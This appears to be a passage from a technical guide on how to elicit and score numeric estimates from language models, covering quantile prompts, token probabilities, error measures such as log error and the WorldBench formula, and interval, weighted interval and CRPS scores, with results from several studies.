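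The interval score can grade an interval directly, but converting the interval into a full distribution requires the evaluator to assume a shape that the model didn't state. For a bell curve, the evaluator divides the width of a 90% interval by 3.29 to get the standard deviation, so a range from 84 to 124 implies a standard deviation of about 12. For lopsided quantities such as costs, the evaluator can do the same calculation on the logarithms of the bounds. Asking for the median as well shows whether the model's uncertainty is lopsided.

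Several *quantiles* give more detail. A quantile is the value below which the model places a given share of the probability, so the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% interval. A program can join the quantiles with straight lines to get the probability of falling below any value between them. It also needs an assumption about what lies beyond the outermost two, unless it grades each quantile separately. Long lists don't work well. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, because long numeric output was brittle. Even then, the model tended to put the high quantiles too low.

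A model can also give a type of distribution and its parameters, such as a bell curve with mean 104 and standard deviation 12. This takes few numbers and yields a complete curve, including the tails. The main risk is that the model gives a parameter on the wrong scale. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for prices and company sizes, takes the logarithm of the median as its first parameter. A model that writes 30 for a price of around 30 dollars has therefore given a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues include this example in their prompt as a warning. The standard distributions also can't represent two peaks, which an answer may need when it is unclear whether a source counts the city or the metropolitan area.

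With repeated sampling, the evaluator asks for a point answer many times and treats the answers as draws from the model's distribution. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) and *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) both use ten samples per question, which is too few to take a 90% interval directly from the samples. Even if the true value came from the same distribution as the ten samples, it would fall outside their range 2 times in 11, so the range is at best an 82% interval. A 90% interval requires at least 19 samples, nearly twice as many.

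The spread of the samples also depends on settings unrelated to the model's knowledge. *Is Capability a Liability?* sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely continuations over unlikely ones, and excluded the least likely continuations. Both settings tend to make the answers more alike. A model that has learned a wrong figure may also repeat it every time, with no spread.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, looked for a way to avoid repeated sampling. They drew 100 samples from Llama-2-7B for each of many number series, then trained a small network to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. The predictions closely matched the spread of the samples, although calibration dropped somewhat on unfamiliar kinds of data. The method requires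 access to the model's internals and can at best reproduce the results of sampling.

The last option is to read the probabilities the model assigns to *tokens*, the short pieces of text it writes one after another. *LLM Processes* (2024) describes how to turn these probabilities into a distribution over numbers. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the probability of the answer 12 is the probability of "1", times the probability of "2" after "1", times the probability that the number then ends. Without the last factor, the result would also include the probabilities of longer numbers such as 120 and 1,200. Dividing an answer's probability by the spacing between possible answers gives a density. If the model writes one decimal place and gives "10.4" a probability of 0.03, the density there is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3.

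One pass through the model gives the density at the reference value, but mapping the whole distribution takes many more. Most providers reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so the method often works only for models that evaluators can run themselves. It also works poorly for models that reason before they answer. Once a model has written "so the total is about 12", nearly all the probability falls on 12, even if it was widely spread before the reasoning began.

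### Comparing formats on the same questions

Few studies have tried more than one format on the same numeric questions. Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for estimates in three formats: the parameters of a distribution, five quantiles, and a mean and standard deviation. The format made no meaningful difference to accuracy or calibration.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a large difference between stated intervals and token probabilities. Their questions ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answers are whole powers of ten. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with lower interval scores being better:

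| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated interval | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage than stated intervals at every level, but a worse interval score at 90%. At that level, the penalty for their wider intervals or larger misses outweighed the benefit of their extra hits. Some of the difference between the methods may come from reasoning, because the prompt for stated intervals let the model reason briefly first, while the other method read the probabilities of the first token of an immediate answer. Epstein and colleagues also designed a version with repeated sampling but dropped it because of the cost.

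*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares repeated sampling with stated probabilities for travel destinations rather than numbers. Repeated requests for a single destination produced nearly the same choice each time, whereas a single request for a distribution spread the probability over about 35 places. The researchers conclude that repeated sampling shows the model's favourite and the stated distribution shows its beliefs. Since the question has no right answer, the experiment can't show which distribution is better calibrated.

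This evidence doesn't show which format is most accurate, so the choice can be made on practical grounds. Five quantiles fit in one reply, work with any provider and don't require the model to convert anything to logarithms.

### A prompt and a parsing procedure

The following prompt asks for five quantiles and fills the gaps described above. It specifies the definition and source for the Somalia question. It also includes a warning that Renda and colleagues give, because without it a model asked about an average may describe how much individual cases vary.

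```
Question: What was Somalia's average consumer price inflation
over the twelve months of 2024, according to [report, edition]?
Unit: percent. Write 7.5 for 7.5%, not 0.075.
```

Give five values that show how unsure you are about this one
published figure, not how much inflation varied between months.
q05: a 5% chance that the figure is below this value
q25: a 25% chance that it is below this value
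q50: a 50% chance that it is below this value
q75: a 75% chance that it is below this value
q95: a 95% chance that it is below this value

If you know little, spread the values widely instead of declining.
You may reason first. End with one JSON object in this form:
{"unit": "percent", "q05": 0, "q25": 0, "q50": 0, "q75": 0, "q95": 0}
Replace the zeros with plain numbers, without commas or words.
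```

A program can then process each reply in this order:

1. Save the whole reply and read only the last JSON object. A program that takes the first number it finds might record 2024 as the inflation rate.
2. Convert units only if the reply names a different one. If the unit says "percent" and the median is 0.075, keep 0.075, because a user would have received the same wrong number. Renda and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B after it misread units and its average error came out orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Reporting unit errors separately would keep such a model in the comparison.
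3. Check that the values never decrease from q05 to q95. If they do, sort them and flag the reply. Sorting can only improve the sum of the five quantile scores, so it does a small favour to models that make this mistake, and the report should say how often each one did.
4. If there is no valid JSON object but the reply clearly states all five values, extract them and check the extraction by hand. Otherwise, send the prompt once more. Allow every model the same number of attempts, then mark the reply as unparseable.
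5. Mark refusals separately from unparseable replies, since declining to answer and botching the format are different failures. Keep both in the data, whatever penalty the final score gives them. If they drop out, a model that declines the hard questions will be graded only on the easy ones.

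## Scoring a single stated number

Most numeric claims are point answers, which leave an evaluator nothing to grade except their distance from the reference value. For an answer $x$ and a reference value $y$, there are four common ways to measure that distance:

- *absolute error*, $|x-y|$
- *squared error*, $(x-y)^2$
- *percentage error*, $|x-y|/y$
- *log error*, $\ln(x/y)$, with its sign dropped unless direction matters

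When the reference value is 100, three answers score as follows:

| Answer | Absolute error | Squared error | Percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 104 | 4 | 16 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.69 |

When the true value is 100, percentage error and log error are nearly the same for an answer of 104, but they differ greatly for large misses. Answers of 1 and 10,000 are both off by a factor of 100, so their log errors are the same size, but their percentage errors are 99% and 9,900%. As long as answers are positive, the percentage error of an underestimate stays below 100%, while that of an overestimate has no limit.

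Absolute and squared error depend on the unit, so an average over populations and fertility rates would almost entirely reflect the populations. Squared error also gives large misses much more weight. If the true value is 100, an answer of 200 has 25 times the absolute error of an answer of 104, but 625 times the squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) explains that businesses have tended to prefer percentage error, which suits quantities that can't be negative, such as demand, sales and costs.

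### The answer each measure rewards

A model that is unsure of a quantity has to reduce its whole predictive distribution to one number, and the best number depends on the measure. Gneiting calls a measure $S$ *consistent* for a summary $t$, such as the mean or the median, if no other answer has a lower expected error:

$$E[S(t,Y)] \le E[S(x,Y)] \quad \text{for every answer } x,$$

where $Y$ follows the model's distribution, whatever that distribution is. Consistency is to point answers what propriety is to distributions.

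Suppose a model's belief about a quantity is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, so the middle 80% of the belief runs from about 53 to 190.

The median, 100, minimizes expected absolute error. It also minimizes expected log error, which is absolute error on a logarithmic scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle. Expected squared error is minimized by the mean, which the long upper tail pulls up to $100\,e^{0.5^2/2} \approx 113$.

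Percentage error is absolute error divided by the true value, so it gives more weight to cases where the true value is small. The answer that minimizes expected percentage error is therefore the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the density at each value $y$ is divided by $y$. For a lognormal belief with median 100 and a log variance of 0.25, the reweighting lowers the mean of the logarithm by that variance, so the best answer is $100\,e^{-0.25} \approx 78$.

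The expected errors for the three answers are:

| Answer | Absolute | Squared | Percentage | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 47.5 | 4,900 | **38%** | 0.45 |
| 100 | **43.4** | 3,820 | 43% | **0.40** |
| 113 | 44.7 | **3,650** | 50% | 0.41 |

A model can thus improve its percentage error from 43% to 38% by cutting every answer by 22%, although its answers would then be too low 69% of the time. The incentive to guess low grows with uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.1, the best answer is 99, but if it is 1, the best answer is 37. A benchmark of hard questions scored by percentage error therefore favours models that guess low. The average signed error would reveal this bias.

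An informed forecaster can lose to an ignorant one when the request doesn't match the error measure. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. A "pessimist" answered 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" answered 5. The pessimist beat the informed forecaster on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and had a percentage error about 18 times smaller. The optimist won on a measure that divides the error by the answer instead of the truth. When the informed forecaster instead gave the best answer for each measure, the absolute error fell to 0.86, and neither rival won on any of the four measures.

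Under right-or-wrong marking with a fixed tolerance, such as 2 either way, the answer most likely to be marked right is the centre of the interval of that width that holds the most probability. For a narrow tolerance, this is close to the *mode*, the peak of the distribution, which is also about 78 for the lognormal belief above. A tolerance of 5% is roughly a fixed distance on the logarithmic scale, so the answer most likely to be marked right is then about 100.

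Language models may tend to give the mode, their most probable answer, even when nobody rewards it. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on models that grade text, repeats the argument that ordinary text generation implicitly minimises exact-match error because it favours the most probable output. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) recommends choosing the answer to suit the error measure, for example by taking the median of several sampled answers for absolute error. *OmniPred* (2024) tested this on a language model trained to predict numerical results. On a set of machine-learning tasks, the median of the samples had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the mean. The median also did considerably better than the most probable answer.

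An evaluation should therefore either announce its measure in advance or ask for a named summary, such as the median, and use a measure that is consistent for it. Gneiting recommends both options for forecasting competitions. Asking for the median is easier to put in a prompt: "Give the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below." Absolute and log error both suit that request. An evaluator who also wants to report squared error should ask for the mean as a separate answer. Evaluators can easily check whether a model gives different numbers for the two by testing it on quantities with lopsided distributions, such as costs.

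A request for the "most likely value", or mode, is harder to score. Gneiting did not know whether any measure was strictly consistent for the mode, but *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the summaries that in general have no such measure.

Published results should include the formula for the error measure, because the names of these measures are ambiguous. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about documents, defines "absolute relative error" as the absolute error divided by the reference value. WorldBench, another benchmark, uses the same name but divides by the larger of the answer and the reference value. If the answer is 200 and the truth is 100, the first formula gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

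### WorldBench

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) was an early test that graded language models by the size of their errors. It used 11 World Bank indicators, including population, GDP, unemployment, maternal mortality, access to electricity and women's share of seats in parliament. Each indicator had figures for about 200 countries, which gave 2,225 questions per model. The paper tested 20 models from 2023, ranging from small open ones such as Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 and Gemini.

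The prompt contained a worked example about Switzerland and an instruction to reply with only the number. The reference value was the average over the three most recent years. A program extracted a number from 88.9% of the replies, and the researchers left out the rest.

The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. Every model's average error was at least 0.1 higher in its worst region than in its best, and Sub-Saharan Africa was the worst region for 75% of the models. The World Bank's North America contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, but the similar error for Europe and Central Asia suggests that the gap with Sub-Saharan Africa doesn't depend on those three.

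The most accurate model had an average error of 0.19, and most models had average errors near 0.4. Giving Cohere's Command model internet search reduced its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Citing a source did not indicate accuracy, as the 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank had an average error of 0.465.

These figures can't be read as ordinary percentage errors. For two positive numbers, dividing the difference by the larger one gives

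$$\frac{|x-y|}{\max(x,y)} = 1-\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)} = 1-e^{-|\ln(x/y)|}.$$

The WorldBench error is therefore a function of the log error that can't exceed 1. It treats half and twice the truth alike, as log error does, but it hardly distinguishes between large misses:

| Answer is off by a factor of | Log error | WorldBench error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
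| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

A hundredfold error scores 0.09 worse than a tenfold error, which is the same as the difference between an exact answer and one that is 10% too high. A model that writes "thousand" instead of "million" scores only about 0.1 worse than if it had been off by a factor of 10. An average score of 0.461 could come from many answers that are each off by a factor of about 1.9, or from a mixture of near-perfect and absurd ones.

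Medians are easier to interpret because they convert directly from one scale to the other. In a version of the results without GPT-4, Moayeri and colleagues report median errors of 0.19 for North America and 0.462 for Sub-Saharan Africa. These correspond to answers off by factors of 1.23 and 1.86, or log errors of 0.21 and 0.62. The median log error was almost three times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa, so "1.5 times" understates the difference for a typical question. The researchers attribute the smaller gap in the averages to outliers in the rich regions, such as Bermuda and Greenland.

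Part of the gap may come from the prompt. When the researchers replaced Switzerland with Mali in the worked example, the average error of the open models fell from 0.515 to 0.466 for Sub-Saharan Africa and rose from 0.346 to 0.379 for North America. The ratio of the two errors dropped from about 1.5 to 1.2. A model that doesn't know a country's figure may give a number close to the one in the example, which is likely to be far off for Chad when the example is Switzerland.

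Faulty reference values are an unlikely explanation. Using a single year instead of the three-year average changed the reference values by only 5.6% on average, far less than the models' errors.

### What newer models get wrong, and by how much

The regional gap persists in newer models, but most of the evidence on official statistics comes from tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. In the tests by Afolabi and colleagues, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, correctly answered 28% or 29% of the English-language questions about Nigerian statistics, compared with 66% to 79% for Britain and the United States. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), which tests reasoning about places, found a much smaller gap. In one setting, eight of nine models were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones, but the largest difference was 5.8 percentage points. Neither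 result can be converted into an error size to compare with WorldBench's.

Two studies report error sizes by country, although they are about opinions and norms. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for richer countries. GDP per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model.

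*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' ratings of social norms with people's. These are its average absolute errors, before and after an adjustment for a constant offset in a model's ratings:

| Model | West | Africa | West, adjusted | Africa, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
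| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4 looks equally accurate in both regions until the offset is removed. Its ratings for Western societies were shifted up or down as a group, which hid how accurately they reflected the differences between norms there.

A model's errors on well-known American statistics can be very small. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for monthly unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023, just before its training data ended. GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for those months and 0.26 points for the following 17. Its error on the daily level of the S&P 500 share index rose from 0.6% to 16.9%.

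Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. Its growth figures appeared to mix the first published estimates with later revisions. GPT-4o's average error on growth was only 0.15 points. Crane and colleagues suggest that differences between models or prompts may explain why they found weaker recall.

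Repeating WorldBench with current models would show whether their errors on African statistics have shrunk to a few percent or are still close to a factor of two.

### Quantities that need a different measure

Percentage error is undefined when the true value is zero, and log error is undefined when either the true value or the model's answer is zero. When the true value is zero, the WorldBench formula gives every positive answer a score of 1, so answers of 1 and 1,000,000 get the same score. Adding a small constant to both numbers avoids the undefined cases, but the score then depends heavily on the constant chosen.

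Percentage error can also mislead when the true value is close to zero. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report an average percentage error of 66% for GPT-4o on monthly changes in US payrolls, although the model correctly placed 96% of the months above or below 200,000 jobs. Its error over the most recent 108 months was 0.00%, so the average over the other 297 must have been about 90%. A few months with almost no change could produce that average. If employment rose by 5,000 and the model answered 50,000, for example, the percentage error would be 900%. A few wildly wrong answers could also produce it. Reporting the average error in thousands of jobs would help distinguish between these explanations, because an answer that is 45,000 too high in a quiet month would no longer stand out.

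Growth rates and inflation can be negative. If the economy shrank by 0.5% and a model says it grew by 0.5%, the logarithmic error is undefined, and the WorldBench formula gives 2, which is above its supposed maximum. Absolute error in percentage points works well for these quantities, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues use it for all their rates.

For percentages near 0 or 100, log error can depend heavily on which share the question asks for. If 99% of households have electricity and a model answers 98%, its log error is 0.01. If the question asks what share lacks electricity, the same mistake turns 1% into 2%, and the log error is 0.69. Absolute error is one percentage point in both versions, which makes it suitable for estimating how many people are affected.

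When the ratio matters at both ends of the scale, evaluators can compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share. Confusing 1% with 2% then gives an error of 0.70, as does confusing 99% with 98%, while confusing 50% with 51% gives only 0.04. Evaluators must first move exact values of 0% and 100% inwards, for example to 0.05% and 99.95% if the source rounds to one decimal place.

Errors in dates should be measured in days or years. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o sets of front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they appeared. For headlines from before the end of its training data, GPT-4o gave the exact date 47% of the time and was off by 9.5 days on average, or about 18 days when it was wrong. It got the year wrong in 1.55% of cases. If each of those answers was off by a year, they contributed almost six of the 9.5 days, and a typical miss was much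 smaller than the 18-day average.

The direction of a date error can matter more than its size. Crane and colleagues asked language models when economic statistics were released. If a model dates a release too early, it will treat unreleased figures as public. Prompts that produced fewer late dates produced more early ones. Signed errors would record this trade-off even if absolute errors stayed the same.

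Some quantities vary so widely that only log error makes sense. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors in powers of ten for one set of rough-estimation problems, whose answers range from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$. For another set, the answer key records only the power of ten. If the true value is 700, the key lists 100, and a perfect answer appears seven times too high. This rounding down makes models appear to overestimate on every such question.

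### When one absurd answer dominates the average

A common objection to scoring by error size is that one slip, such as writing "billion" for "million", can dominate an average. How much this matters depends on the measure and the kind of average. Suppose two models each answer ten questions. Model A is 2% too high on nine and gives 1,000 times the correct value on the tenth. Model B is 30% too high on all ten.

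| Summary of the ten errors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 9,992% | 30% |
| Mean log error | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Mean log error, capped at a factor of 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Mean WorldBench error | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Median percentage error | 2% | 30% |

The objection is right about percentage error, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. If A makes the same slip once in a thousand questions, its mean percentage error is still 102%, and B looks better. Squared error would make A look even worse. But A's mean log error would fall to 0.027, a tenth of B's, so the objection is much weaker when an evaluator uses log error and asks enough questions.

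Such slips are frequent enough to matter. *OmniPred* reports that its model often produced extreme outliers on realistic tasks, usually because it got the exponent or the leading digits wrong. Lopez-Lira and colleagues left ten outliers, among thousands of answers, out of their plots of GPT-4o's errors on the Nasdaq share index, but kept them in the averages. The average error was 1.8% for the Nasdaq and 0.6% for the S&P 500. Ten answers that were each ten times too high would be enough to explain most of that difference.

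An absurd answer may also deserve a heavy penalty, because a user who puts a thousandfold error into a budget is much worse off than one whose figures are all 30% too high. The median hides this risk, because a model could be absurdly wrong on 49% of the questions and have the same median error as a model that never is. The median also isn't an average of scores, so the argument that a consistent measure rewards a particular summary doesn't apply to it.

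Before penalising an absurd answer, the evaluator should check that the model gave it. Moayeri and colleagues read 945 random replies and found that their program had extracted the wrong number from 1.3% of them. Among 825 replies with errors above 0.85, the share was 6.3%. Parsing mistakes are more common among large errors, so those are the best place to look for them.

The prompt can also prevent some slips. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) specifies a unit and, for many indicators, the expected number of digits, such as four digits for housing starts in thousands. This suits a forecasting test, where the scale is common knowledge, but it would reveal part of the answer in a recall test.

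A *cap* limits how much any one answer can count. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), a collection of rough-estimation problems, awards between 0 and 1 point per answer. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) writes the rule as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\tfrac{1}{3}\left|\log_{10}(x/y)\right|\right).$$

An answer of 200 when the truth is 100 scores 0.90, and an answer that is too high or too low by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

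The evaluator has to choose the cap before seeing the results, because the cap can change the ranking. In the table above, model A narrowly wins with a cap at a factor of 10 and would lose with one at 20. A cap can also change which answer a model should give. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to a true value of 1, 25% to 1,000 and 35% to 1,000,000, perhaps because a table could be in units, thousands or millions. The median, 1,000, minimizes the expected log error. With a cap at a factor of 10, the best answer is 1, because every wrong option gets the same capped error and 1 is the most likely value. The risk that a cap changes the best answer is small when the model's probability distribution has a single peak and is symmetric on the log scale, as in the lognormal example.

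Where squared error is the natural measure, *Huber loss* is a milder remedy than a cap. It grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so an extreme answer still counts for more than a moderate one. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) identifies which summary of a forecaster's predictive distribution has the lowest expected loss, so an evaluator can still tell forecasters what to report.

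For most benchmarks of positive quantities, mean log error with a generous cap is the best main score. A cap at a factor of 1,000 is reasonable, since few users would care whether an answer was a thousand or a million times too large. Also reporting the median error and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 10 would show whether a high mean comes from many moderate errors or a few huge ones.

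A fixed cap can also serve as the penalty for replies without a usable number. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, instead gave such replies the largest log error in the same dataset. Under that rule, the penalty for a missing answer depends on the worst answer any model gave, so adding one erratic model to the comparison could lower the scores of all the others.

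## Scoring intervals and whole distributions

A model's stated range can miss the reference value or be too wide to be useful. A score for ranges therefore has to penalize both misses and width, and set how much each counts relative to the other. If that weighting is wrong, a model can score better by stating a range that doesn't match its actual uncertainty.

### How the interval score works

Call the bounds $l$ and $u$, the reference value $y$ and the nominal level $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% interval. The interval score is

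$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score is the width of the interval plus, after a miss, $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the nearer bound to the reference value. For a 90% interval the multiplier is 20. If the reference value is 104, three 90% intervals score as follows:

| Interval | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Interval score |
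|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 106 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 99 to 101 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 62 |
| 0 to 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The interval from 0 to 200 gets the worst score even though it contains the reference value. The interval from 99 to 101 would get an equally bad score only if the reference value lay 9.9 beyond one of its endpoints.

The multiplier $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Suppose the model's belief has density $f$ and the probability of a value below $x$ is $F(x)$. The expected score is

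$$E = u-l+\frac{2}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{l}(l-y)f(y)\,dy+\frac{2}{\alpha}\int_{u}^{\infty}(y-u)f(y)\,dy,$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial u}=1-\frac{2}{\alpha}\bigl(1-F(u)\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial l}=-1+\frac{2}{\alpha}F(l).$$

Both first derivatives are zero when $F(l)=\alpha/2$ and $1-F(u)=\alpha/2$, so the best bounds leave half of $\alpha$ in each tail. The second derivatives, $2f(u)/\alpha$ and $2f(l)/\alpha$, are never negative, so this is a minimum. For a 90% interval, raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 20 if the value lies above the new bound. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a value exceeds 1 in 20.

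An interval with equal tails isn't always the narrowest one with the required probability. For the lognormal belief from the previous section, with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 44 to 228. An interval from 31 to 195 also holds 90% of the probability and is narrower, because nearly all of the remaining 10% lies above it. But its expected interval score is worse, at 267 compared with 250 for the equal-tailed interval.

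A prompt that asks for "the narrowest range that you are 90% sure of" doesn't match the interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for several broad classes of distributions, no score makes the true narrowest interval the best report. Asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles avoids the problem. Brehmer and Gneiting also showed that, for equal-tailed intervals, the interval score is essentially the only suitable score that treats both ends of the interval alike and doesn't change when the interval and the true value shift by the same amount.

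An evaluator could instead fix the width and ask the model where to place the interval. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that the only suitable score is then essentially whether the value falls inside. This is right-or-wrong marking with a tolerance. The interval's position shows where the model thinks the value lies, but not how unsure it is.

### Why interval scores need the same nominal level

Interval scores depend on the nominal level even when the model's knowledge stays the same. For a bell-curve belief with standard deviation $\sigma$, an honest interval has an expected score of $4\sigma\varphi(z)/\alpha$. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the centre to each bound, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. With $\sigma = 5$ this gives:

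| Nominal level | Expected interval score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.7 |
| 80% | 17.5 |
| 90% | 20.6 |
| 95% | 23.4 |
| 99% | 28.9 |

A model that gives honest 50% intervals would thus appear more than twice as good as an equally informed model that gives honest 99% intervals. Multiplying each score by $\alpha/2$ would instead favor the model that gives 99% intervals, because the expected score would fall from 3.2 at 50% to 0.14 at 99%.

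The scores Epstein and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini rose much faster than these, from 27.9 at 90% to 237.6 at 99%. An honest forecaster's score would rise by only 40% if its belief followed a bell curve. The model's coverage stayed near 63% at both levels, while the multiplier for misses rose from 20 to 200. Most of the increase therefore came from heavier penalties for misses that the model should have avoided by widening its intervals.

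### From quantiles to a whole distribution

Each bound of an equal-tailed interval is a quantile, and an evaluator can also score it separately. For a stated quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the *quantile score* is

$$\text{QS}_\tau = \begin{cases} 2\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ 2(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q.\end{cases}$$

At the 95% level, each unit by which the reference value exceeds the quantile adds 1.9 to the score, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. The derivative of the expected score with respect to $q$ is $2(F(q)-\tau)$, so the expected score is lowest when $q$ is the value with probability $\tau$ below it. At the 50% level the weights are equal, and the quantile score is the absolute error of the median.

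The interval score is the sum of the quantile scores of the two bounds, divided by $\alpha$. For the interval from 99 to 101 and a reference value of 104, the lower bound scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the upper bound scores 1.9 × 3 = 5.7. The sum is 6.2, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 62, as in the table above.

Software and papers differ on whether the quantile score includes a factor of 2. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, include it and note that a 2014 energy forecasting competition used a score half as large. Published figures can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

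Bracher and colleagues wrote their guide for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups. Each group gave a median and 11 intervals, with nominal levels from 10% to 98%. To grade them together, the guide uses the *weighted interval score*, or WIS. For a median $m$ and $K$ intervals it is

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

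With these weights, the WIS is the average of the quantile scores. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

The WIS also works with the five-quantile prompt given earlier, which yields a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval. Suppose a model gives 91.8, 96.6, 100, 103.4 and 108.2, and the reference value is 104. The quantile scores are 1.22, 3.70, 4.00, 0.90 and 0.42, so the WIS is 2.05. About 1.01 of this comes from the width of the intervals and 1.04 from predicting too low. Over many questions, the same split shows whether wide intervals, low predictions or high predictions add most to a model's WIS.

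Averaging the quantile score over every level from 0 to 1 gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The five numbers above are quantiles of a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, whose CRPS is 2.38. The Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles of the same curve give a WIS of 2.12. Both WIS figures are lower than the CRPS because a larger share of their levels is in the tails, where quantile scores are small. An evaluator who wants to compare models' WIS should therefore use the same levels for all of them. But the difference between WIS and CRPS need not affect rankings. When Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from a flu forecasting contest, the models' average WIS and average CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

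### CRPS and the log score

The usual definition of CRPS works with thresholds instead of quantiles. If $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the value is at most $x$, then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx,$$

where the second term is 1 if the reference value is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. The result is in the unit of the question, such as dollars or kilometres. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, it is

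$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

For repeated samples, a third form of CRPS is the most convenient:

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model's distribution. Suppose four samples are 96, 100, 102 and 110, and the reference value is 104. The average distance from the reference value is 5. The average distance between two different samples is 7.33, so the score is 5 − 3.67 = 1.33. If a program also counts the zero distance between each sample and itself, the average distance between samples falls to 5.5 and the score rises to 2.25. The version in Waghmare and Ziegel uses only different samples, which estimates the CRPS of the underlying distribution without bias. The choice matters when an evaluator draws only ten samples, so the results should state it.

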